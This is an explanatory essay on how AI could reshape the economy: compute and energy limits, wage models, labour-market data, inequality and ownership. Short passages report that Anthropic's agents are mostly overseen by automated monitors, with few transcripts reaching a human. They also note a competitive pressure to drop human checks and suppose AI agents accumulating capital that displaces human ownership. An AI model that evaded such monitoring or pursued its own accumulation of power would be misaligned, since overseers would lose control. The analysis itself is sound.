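OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 44 per cent of its stock, to run its models. If the whole world's stock were split and used in the same way, the median estimate would rise to nearly 100 million digital workers. The interval would run from about 5 million, a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, to 4 billion, which is more than all of it. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a doubling of the US workforce.

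A newer figure comes from a direct count of AI agents, which are running copies of a model that carry out tasks in many steps. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) adds that Claude, Anthropic's model, was not fully autonomous in any area of this work that the company measured. The count alone doesn't show how much work the agents did, because an agent may be doing an engineer's job or checking one file.

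### Counting thought

There may be no good unit for comparing human and machine thought. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of four world-class players who suggested moves and tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that ability can outweigh numbers. It also shows why calling a system "equivalent to so many humans" means little once it can do things that no number of humans could.

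They estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one year what would have taken 300 billion hours of research by laboratory methods. At 2,000 hours a year, that is the work of 150 million researchers, or 15 times as many as exist. By this measure, humans already did only about 6 per cent of the world's research that year and AlphaFold did the rest by working on one kind of problem, though biologists would not recognise that description of their field.

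Prices seem to make output easier to measure, but they fall when something becomes abundant. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that farming became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1 per cent of American GDP, although people eat as much as ever. AI's output could likewise grow enormously in quantity while its share of spending stayed modest, if people spent most of their money on things only other people could provide. Whether enough such things would remain depends on demand for human work.

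Research effort also has diminishing returns. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, it has to rise about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century's worth of technological progress into that decade. Humans would by then contribute less than 0.2 per cent of the effort, but technology would be advancing only about ten times as fast as it does now.

### Power stations, copper and robots

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that existing AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. In several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, the computing power for running AI grows 10,000-fold in a decade. OpenAI's computing power recently grew about a third faster than its power capacity each year. If the whole industry did the same for ten years, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 5,600 gigawatts, more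 than the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world's power stations now generate on average for all uses.

Growth on that scale is therefore impossible without a huge expansion of electricity supply. More efficient software, which accounts for most of the 25-fold figure, could raise the number of AI systems without more power, but it cannot keep improving forever. It is also unclear how much energy AI would need to do a large part of the world's work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models AI doing work equal to half of all human labour. Its revised estimate of the electricity required is much lower than its first but still significant, and depends heavily on how many tokens a useful piece of work takes.

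MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to remove the limit by building more power stations. They describe an industrial explosion in which robots make factories, chips and more robots, and human labour no longer limits production. By their figures, covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts with solar panels would raise the world's energy supply a hundredfold. At today's copper content, those panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the world's estimated reserves and resources. But they argue that the Earth's crust holds far more copper at lower concentrations, and that better panels would probably use less.

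Robots are further behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose models to that of an extremely drunk person, and guess that manufacturers make roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year. In a deliberately simple example, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years, a growth rate of about 28 per cent. This is close to the 30 per cent in the table, so the table's AI sector is growing about as fast as factories could if they built one another at roughly today's construction speeds.

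Some researchers think output might eventually double every few months, partly because a robot that replaced a worker on $50,000 a year could pay for itself within six months. But that calculation uses today's wages and prices, which would probably fall as robots multiplied.

If AI growth hit a ceiling, people would regain their share only slowly. Suppose AI output stopped growing in year 25, when humans produced a tenth of the total, and human output kept growing at 3 per cent a year. People would need another 73 years to get back to half.

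### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that what AI can do and how far people use it are separate matters. They expect adoption to take decades, because firms and public bodies have to reorganise before they gain much from a new technology. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods.

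The use of AI agents has been uneven so far. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that programmers took to agents first and that other industries were only beginning to test them. Human review can limit output even in programming. At Anthropic, it has become the bottleneck because Claude produces so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

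Slow adoption would lower the AI growth rate in the formula. With AI output growing at 10 per cent a year instead of 30, parity takes 66 years and the human share reaches 1 per cent only after 131. That would give governments several more decades to prepare, but the share still falls towards zero as long as AI output grows faster than human output. If staff slow a firm's software down by checking it, the firm also has a reason to drop the checks, a competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

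The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to flatten the trend, because the company has seen no flattening yet. That is weak evidence, since growth towards a ceiling can look exponential until it gets fairly close.

### Share and influence

Output gives influence to whoever decides how to use it. Machines already do nearly all the world's arithmetic, but people decide what to do with the results. At present, a fairly small number of people make those decisions for AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. As long as owners control their systems, a fall in the human share of output moves influence from some people to others.

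A small group can also govern a much larger one. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service administered a country of nearly 300 million people. They could do so only because Indian soldiers, clerks and tax collectors mostly followed their orders, and British rule became untenable as that cooperation broke down. If people made up 1 per cent of a civilisation's minds, their ability to govern it would likewise depend on whether AI systems kept doing what they asked, a factor the share formula leaves out.

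The human share matters more when people and AI firms compete for the same resources. In year 34 of the table, AI firms could outbid people for land or electricity by 99 to 1 if each side spent in proportion to its output. A small human share also limits how much people can check for themselves. Mint reports that Anthropic's software screened more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to a human. Anthropic's staff can still change the rules or shut the agents down, but for almost everything the agents do, the staff rely on other software to detect when that is needed.

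## Whether human work would still be needed

Work can be essential even if it makes up a small share of output, as farming does. People who produced 1 per cent of a superintelligent civilisation's output might also be essential if AI could not do their work, or could do it only at great expense.

### Looms and horses

The economist James Bessen estimates that machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. If Americans had kept buying the same amount of cloth, 49 in 50 weavers would have lost their jobs. But cloth became so cheap that mills sold more than fifty times as much, and the number of weavers rose.

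Those weavers kept their jobs because power looms still needed someone to fix broken threads, which was the last 2 per cent of the labour. Each weaver now produced fifty times as much cloth. But power looms could do the whole job of British handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed.

Cheaper goods also left people with money to spend on other things, and new occupations arose to supply those things. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 worked in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940.

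AI would break this pattern if it could do both the leftover steps and the new jobs. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for instance, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do all of these could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

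In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected human labour to lose its importance in production, as horses had when farmers bought tractors.

Machines also raised the demand for horses for a long time. Railways moved far more goods than carts had, and horses were needed to haul those goods to and from the station. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, some seventy years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. By 1924 there were fewer than two million, because motor vehicles could do the short trips too. Demand for horses had risen for decades before it fell, so the similar record for human workers is weak evidence about what happens once machines can do the steps that still need people.

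Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people are customers as well as workers, and they may want some things from one another that they would not accept from a machine. Most horses in rich countries today are kept for pleasure, a use that tractors have not taken over.

### Trading with a better producer

Economists often answer the horse comparison with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they give up to make each good. For example, an hour of compute might make 100 units of good A or 100 of good B, while a person might make 1 of A or 5 of B in the same time.

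| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The person should make B. In an hour, she could make 1 unit of A herself, or make 5 units of B and trade them for up to 5 units of A. The owner of the compute also gains if he gives her slightly less than 5 units of A, because her 5 units of B free up 0.05 compute-hours, or three minutes, in which his machines can make 5 units of A.

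The three minutes a machine needs to match her hour of work also limit her wage. If an hour of compute costs $1, her employer can get the same 5 units from a machine for 5 cents, so he will never pay her more than 5 cents an hour. Both still gain from trade, but her wage may not be enough to live on.

If the price of compute fell to 10 cents an hour, the most she could earn would fall to half a cent. But both goods would also be ten times cheaper, so an hour's work would still buy 5 units of either. She would struggle to afford things that compute does not make cheaper, such as land. If a room costs $5 a day, she would have to work 100 hours to pay for one day, even at her earlier wage of 5 cents an hour.

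Clark argues that there was always a wage at which every English horse could have stayed in work, but that it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. The comparison between human workers and horses is therefore compatible with the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that a profitable trade exists but does not determine how much the weaker party gets from it.

### Korinek and Suh: wages that rise before they fall

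Korinek and Suh divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially as computing improves, and only people can do the rest. Producing anything takes the full range of tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

Whether human work would still be needed depends largely on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, machines would eventually do all of them. If there isn't, some tasks would always remain for people, although there may be too few to keep wages up.

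Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, and Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. People earn more than machines as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. The right-hand side of the condition is then about 1.6, well below 4.6, so labour is scarce. If capital per unit of labour stayed at 4.6, the condition would fail once machines could do 82 per cent of tasks. There would then be too many people for the work that only people could do, and some would have to compete with machines for other tasks. Wages would fall to what a unit of capital earns, even though 18 per cent of tasks still needed a person.

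Automation raises wages at first, because it puts plentiful capital to work alongside scarce people, and lowers them later, because it crowds people into fewer tasks. With capital fixed, Korinek and Suh's wage formula peaks when machines can do 58 per cent of tasks, slightly below the point at which their simulations begin. Wages keep rising in the simulations only when investment adds capital quickly enough. The outcome depends on a race between automation and investment, which they run in four scenarios:

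- In the "business as usual" scenario, complexity has no upper limit and the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Output grows at about 2 per cent a year, and wages grow with it indefinitely.
- In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can, full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything.
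- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, machines rapidly take over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

The five- and 20-year timelines come from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the scenarios show what would follow from those timelines but aren't evidence for them.

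When complexity has no limit, their equations give the following long-run results, with their other assumptions unchanged.

| Fall in the fraction of tasks left to people, per year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 8% | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | falls to zero |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | falls to zero |
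| 20% | 18% | none, after a collapse | falls to zero |

Wages can grow at 12 per cent a year while labour's share of income disappears. Korinek and Suh write that labour's share approaches one in this middle range, but that must be a slip, because wages that grow more slowly than output make up a shrinking share of it.

These growth rates also require the economy to save and invest 56 per cent of its output, far more than rich countries do. If it saved 30 per cent, growth under the same equations could not exceed 5 per cent a year, and wages would collapse if the fraction of tasks left to people fell by more than 5 per cent a year. Workers would fare worst in a country that automated quickly but invested little.

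After a collapse, the wage is about 64 per cent below its level at the start of the simulations. Korinek and Suh also show that a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, worsens the outlook for wages. If such a resource accounts for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Automated research could push wages up, because faster technological progress makes people as well as machines more productive. Korinek and Suh leave open which effect would be larger.

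### Restrepo: employed but not missed

Restrepo (2025) needs fewer assumptions in *We Won't be Missed*. The first is that AI will become able to do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of compute, though some tasks may need vastly more than others. The second is that total compute will grow without limit, at whatever speed.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which likely includes producing energy, growing food and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back. His examples include the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

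AI would end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, so comparative advantage would not reserve any of it for people. Suppose that AI produced all the energy and people did all the science. Energy production would grow with compute, but the amount of science would stay roughly the same, and growth would stall until somebody assigned compute to science as well. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, but production would no longer depend on them.

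If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output that a unit of compute produces. Human labour has become something that adds to compute, and growth no longer requires any more of it. A worker earns A times the compute she saves, which is the 5-cent limit in a more general form. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. Supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays even less than the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise someone would automate it.

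Nobody knows how large H is. Restrepo cites estimates of the human brain's computing power that range from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 chip manages roughly 10¹⁵. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as the worker's brain has, and an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, the highest possible wage would be between $2 and $2,000 an hour. A $2 cap would drastically cut the pay of most workers in rich countries, but almost nobody earns enough to be affected by a $2,000 cap.

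On the same estimates, eight billion brains would have between 500 and 500,000 times the computing power of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, it would match the brains in roughly six to twelve years, and labour's share could then be at most a half. Electricity shortages could delay this considerably, and the limit on labour's share applies only once AI can do all the work.

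Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute and people produce everything by their labour alone. In Korinek and Suh's model, people with no capital would earn exactly the wage that remains after the collapse. Workers today earn much more than that because they use machines, buildings and land. Restrepo's result therefore guarantees only that workers won't earn less than they could produce by their labour alone. He accepts that the guarantee fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources, though he thinks AI would also expand the supply of land and energy.

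Automation would affect workers differently depending on whether compute or algorithms limited it. If AI could do the work but compute were scarce, firms would automate gradually and people would have time to move to other tasks. If compute were plentiful and firms were waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough could suddenly cut the pay of everyone with a particular skill, while workers whose tasks were not yet automated earned large premiums.

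Restrepo thinks many people might keep familiar jobs in hotels, theatres and restaurants. But in the world he describes, half of all workers could stop working with little effect on living standards, whereas today the economy would collapse. A society could therefore have full employment even if its workforce were vestigial.

### Scarce compute and things only people can make

The economist and blogger Noah Smith made the best-known case for optimism in "Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI" (2024). He argues that compute will always be limited, and that every hour of it spent on one job is unavailable for another. If AI could earn far more by designing materials than by treating patients, it might be more profitable to leave patients to human doctors, even though AI was better at medicine. People could charge more for the work left to them as AI's other uses became more valuable.

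In the earlier example, the most a person could earn was 5 per cent of the price of a compute-hour. If demand pushed that price from $1 to $1,000, she could earn up to $50 an hour. But a price that high would encourage companies to build more chips and power stations until the price fell. It could stay high if energy ran short, but then people would pay more for energy too. Smith recognises that this could put people in the horse's position, and suggests that governments could limit how much energy AI uses.

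Another argument that human work would still be needed is that people sometimes care who did the work, which more compute cannot change. Crowds still watch human chess players, although a phone can beat the world champion, and a perfect copy of a Vermeer sells for a tiny fraction of the original's price.

Suppose that such goods and services took 10 per cent of all spending, and that nearly all of this money went to the people who provided them. Labour's share of income could then never fall below about 10 per cent. It is now around 60 per cent in the United States, where Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell to 10 per cent, total wages would equal the whole of today's economy, two-thirds more than workers earn now. But buyers would need an income, and if most people had little to live on except wages, much would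 depend on what they received from capital or the state.

Restrepo's first assumption, that enough compute can make up for any lack of human contact, rules this out. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor for the sake of the human touch. Few would, but medicine favours his argument because patients mostly want to get well. The argument is much weaker for a friend's wedding speech or a football match, where the person is a large part of what people value.

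Laws can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might keep human even when machines could do them. In their model, enough such jobs can keep wages growing. They also consider a government that slows automation in the baseline AGI scenario to maximise wage growth. The government can leave automation alone for about 14 years, but then has to slow it. Wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but output eventually ends up as a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

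A legal requirement of this kind would therefore become more expensive every year. It might also become harder to defend if AI judges proved less biased than human ones. A rule that a human must sign every decision can also keep someone in a paid job without requiring them to do useful work.

### The cost of involving people

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a common comparison of people next to AGI with ants next to people. Some argue that even with a gap that large, people and AGI could still trade usefully, because AGI's time would have value. But people rarely employ ants, even though ants could clean the insides of pipes, partly because nobody can explain the job to them.

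David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar point about human workers to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said comparative advantage might in principle keep everyone employable at some wage, but it leaves out the trouble of dealing with people. His example was that firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. He expects that once machines are better surgeons, people will regard a hospital that uses a human surgeon as irresponsible.

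In the earlier example, an hour of a person's work saves three minutes of compute. If an AI system needed four minutes to explain the job to her and check the results, employing her would cost more than it saved, even if she worked for nothing. Mistakes could have the same effect. If one hour in a thousand led to an error that cost $100 to fix, mistakes would cost an average of 10 cents an hour, twice what her work was worth.

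The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds, because the law bans child labour mainly to protect children, and factories employed many children before the ban. AI might also make people easier to employ by translating for them, training them and catching their errors early.

Duvenaud's argument applies best to tightly connected production, such as a factory in which one slow worker holds up a hundred machines, and much less to work such as cutting hair. People could also avoid the overhead of dealing with AI systems by trading with one another, if they could still afford the land and energy they needed.

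### What the job data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

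The 19 per cent is relative to employment in the less exposed occupations. If that had grown by 10 per cent, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by only about 11 per cent. The gap could also reflect something other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

In an earlier edition, which reported a gap of 16 per cent, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm. They also found that the gap remained without technology companies, and that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting it. These checks make interest rates a less likely explanation, though higher rates could still lead a firm to cut junior programmers before junior nurses. The data include workers' occupations, but not whether their employers use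 AI.

Other studies have found little or no effect. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. The first version of their study, published in 2025, ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent, but the records ended in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. According to Digital Applied (2026), a guide by a digital agency, an Anthropic study published in March 2026 found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers. The study also found that young people were about 14 per cent less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations, but that result was only marginally significant.

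These findings may be compatible. Firms can respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and beginners are too small a part of the workforce to affect national averages much.

The latest monthly job figures are hard to interpret. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4 per cent because 178,000 people left the workforce. With more people retiring and fewer immigrating, the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The figures also change a lot after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) first reported a gain of 165,000 jobs for October, and the November release cut the combined total for September and October by 78,000.

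AI is also creating work, at least for now. Factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 after cutting 113,000 in 2025, and construction firms added 95,000, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). This is partly due to a boom in data centre construction, which reached a record annual pace of $105 billion in October. We would expect something like this from Korinek and Suh's model, in which investment raises the demand for labour while automation lowers it. Wages also rise at first in their baseline AGI scenario, so we cannot tell from a healthy labour market today whether we are in that scenario or in business as usual.

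Many firms have yet to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on answers to a Census Bureau question. A firm in which one person drafts emails with a chatbot may count as a user, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures what they can do by how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, was less than four minutes. Recent estimates of the horizon's doubling time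 range from about three months to a little over four.

If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little over two years. But METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for most jobs. In METR's original 2025 study, the best model's horizon was about an hour at 50 per cent reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. The tasks were mostly self-contained software tasks that could be scored automatically, and models did worse on messier ones. A long horizon on such tasks is weak evidence that a model could do a job that involves calming an angry customer or remembering what a colleague decided months ago.

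It also does not show what fraction of all work AI can do, which is the quantity that matters in Korinek and Suh's model. They chose their starting value of 61 per cent to fit labour's present share of income rather than measuring it from a list of tasks, so nobody knows how close the economy is to the 82 per cent at which wages would collapse without new investment. Restrepo's conditions are clearly further off, because they require AI that can do all physical work as well, and current general-purpose robots are still too clumsy to replace most plumbers, nurses or cooks.

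## Whether people could live on ownership instead of work

Many people already live comfortably without working, on pensions, rents and dividends. If machines did all the work, everyone might live that way, as long as people owned the machines or governments taxed the machines' output and shared the revenue. The world now produces about $14,000 of goods and services per person each year. If machines multiplied that by ten, and half of it went into building more machines, dividing the rest equally would give everyone $70,000 a year without wages.

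The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is compatible with this, because the income from growing output goes to whoever owns the capital.

### Retiring among the machines

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she needs neighbours who respect her property, and it matters much less whether they share her tastes. In *The Age of Em*, all humans are in this position. According to MIT IDE, Hanson expects brain emulations to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

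The ems could presumably take the retirees' property by force. Hanson argues that they may be reluctant to, because ems and humans would rely on the same legal and financial systems (quoted in economist Bryan Caplan's reply on Econlib, 2016). If a court let one firm seize a pensioner's shares, other shareholders would have reason to worry, and lenders would charge more to cover the risk.

Ems would also age in a sense, and Hanson expects each to work for perhaps a century of subjective time before retiring to a slower speed. A rule that protects retirees would therefore protect an em's own future, which is the same reason today's workers have to defend pensions. But the AI systems that companies now build don't retire, so they would lack this motive unless someone gave them savings of their own.

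Caplan calls Hanson's argument "much weaker than it looks", and the treatment of Native Americans is a counterexample. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that they could occupy their land but not sell it to private buyers. Settlers went on trading land with one another while their government took most of the Native Americans' land. A legal system can evidently deny property rights to one group without making everyone else fear for their own, if the boundary between the groups is clear. The boundary between people and machines is very clear. Excluding people would be harder if humans and AI systems held shares in the same companies through the same funds.

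In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson prefers contracts to trying to control what later generations will want. He suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, which he considers much easier than proving that every future AI system will have benign values. A commenter objected that property is itself a social convention. A contract protects a retiree only while somebody is willing to enforce it.

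### Who owns the machines now

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are worth little without workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality.

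Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. The poorer half keep about half their wealth in housing, and a modest house does nothing to help produce chips, robots or energy. Britain has a similar pattern. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes modelling by International Monetary Fund economists in which British workers with the highest incomes depended least on wages and held the most wealth.

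Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all the income. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest it might settle around 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

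Ordinary savers may also be unable to get the best returns. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and usually only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into them while they grow fastest.

The outlook is worse in poor countries, which have been catching up with rich ones by employing underused workers to run imported machines. This no longer works once machines can run without workers. A garment worker in Bangladesh who owns no shares would have nothing to retire on, and her government could tax only the machines in its jurisdiction.

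The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that this happens only if machines can replace people perfectly or if capital grows faster than labour without limit. Capital can keep outgrowing labour only if returns stay high forever. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year on top of depreciation, and rapid progress raises depreciation by making machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so chips would have to earn around 35 per cent a year before anyone wanted to buy more. Albrecht thinks capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there.

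Workers would then be much better off than if they earned nothing. But if capital took 70 per cent of income, labour's share would be half what it is in the United States today, and people without capital would depend on that smaller share.

### Spending and reinvesting

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes an argument that AI would freeze the distribution of wealth. If everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same return, and all fortunes would grow at the same rate. The argument holds only if everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth.

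Suppose that capital earns 20 per cent a year after depreciation, compounded continuously. Two people start with equal wealth. One spends 5 per cent of hers each year and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years,

her wealth has grown by a factor of e^(0.15 × 50) ≈ 1,800

his wealth has grown by a factor of e^(0.20 × 50) ≈ 22,000

and the ratio of hers to his is e^(−0.05 × 50) ≈ 0.08

She is about 1,800 times richer than she was, but has only 8 per cent as much as he does. The rate of return doesn't affect that ratio. If the return were 6 per cent, she would still have 8 per cent of his wealth, but her own would have grown by only about two-thirds.

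Few people would reinvest everything for 50 years, but a trust can. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and to foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must generally pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were 20 per cent. An AI system that owned property and spent money only on running itself would also save nearly all its income.

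### Land as the test

A person can fall far behind others in wealth without suffering if machines can make more of everything she needs. Her wealth buys 1,800 times as many shoes as before, and she is no worse off because someone else could buy 22,000 times as many. She is in trouble only if she needs something in fixed supply, most clearly land, that owners whose wealth is growing faster also want.

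Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at about 5 per cent, with little sign of a rise. If land keeps a constant share of all income and the economy grows as fast as the reinvestors' wealth, rents would grow 22,000-fold over the 50 years while her spending grew 1,800-fold. If the land for her home and food took 5 per cent of her budget at the start, it would take 61 per cent by the end. If it took 10 per cent at the start, she could no longer afford it after 46 years, even if she gave up everything else.

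She could move to a taller building and eat food grown under lamps, which needs less land but more energy. Machines can produce more energy, unlike land, but only while there is room for solar panels. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100 per cent if panels and robot factories fill the world. Rents would then rise faster than even the reinvestors' fortunes.

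The sunlight striking the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would need all of it within about 45 years if its energy use grew as fast as its output. More efficient machines or factories in space could postpone this, but growth that fast can't continue for long on Earth without competition for places to put things.

Someone who owns her plot outright pays no rent, so even a cheap house protects her fairly well against being outbid by the rich, though it does little to help her wealth keep up with theirs. A property tax based on the land's market value would remove that protection unless the government shared out the proceeds.

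If it did, and taxed away the full rent of all land, each person would receive the rent of an average plot. Outside Antarctica, there are about 1.6 hectares of land per person, of which farming uses about 0.6. The payment would rise with rents, so it should always cover a home and enough farmland to feed the recipient, as long as the population did not grow too much. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on resources can do little about inequality while resources earn only 5 per cent of income, but it could still protect people's basic needs. However, a worldwide payment would require countries with a lot of land per person to share with crowded ones, which they show little sign of wanting to do.

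### Owners who lose control

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge writes that humanity would resemble an aristocracy living off a productive AI population. He points out that Europe's landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, but became minor figures within a century or two.

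During industrialisation, the valuable assets changed from farmland to factories and railways, and most of the growth came from new firms that the old landowners did not own. Landowners also could not charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because he knew more than they did about what a factory could earn there. Index funds only partly solve the problem of missing out on new firms, since they mostly contain companies that are already large.

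Beren expects AI agents to accumulate capital in the same way. If 1 per cent of ownership passes to newcomers in each round of growth, and none comes back, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents probably keep less than half of new value in practice. If they kept half in every round, they would own about a thousandth of the economy after ten rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so their share would shrink sooner.

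In this calculation, human ownership disappears only if the newcomers are AI systems that own things themselves. In the Industrial Revolution, the newcomers were other people. One commenter on Beren's essay said that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, and that few of their descendants can be living on rents. The Grosvenor family still owns a large part of Mayfair, but the family was lucky that London grew over its fields.

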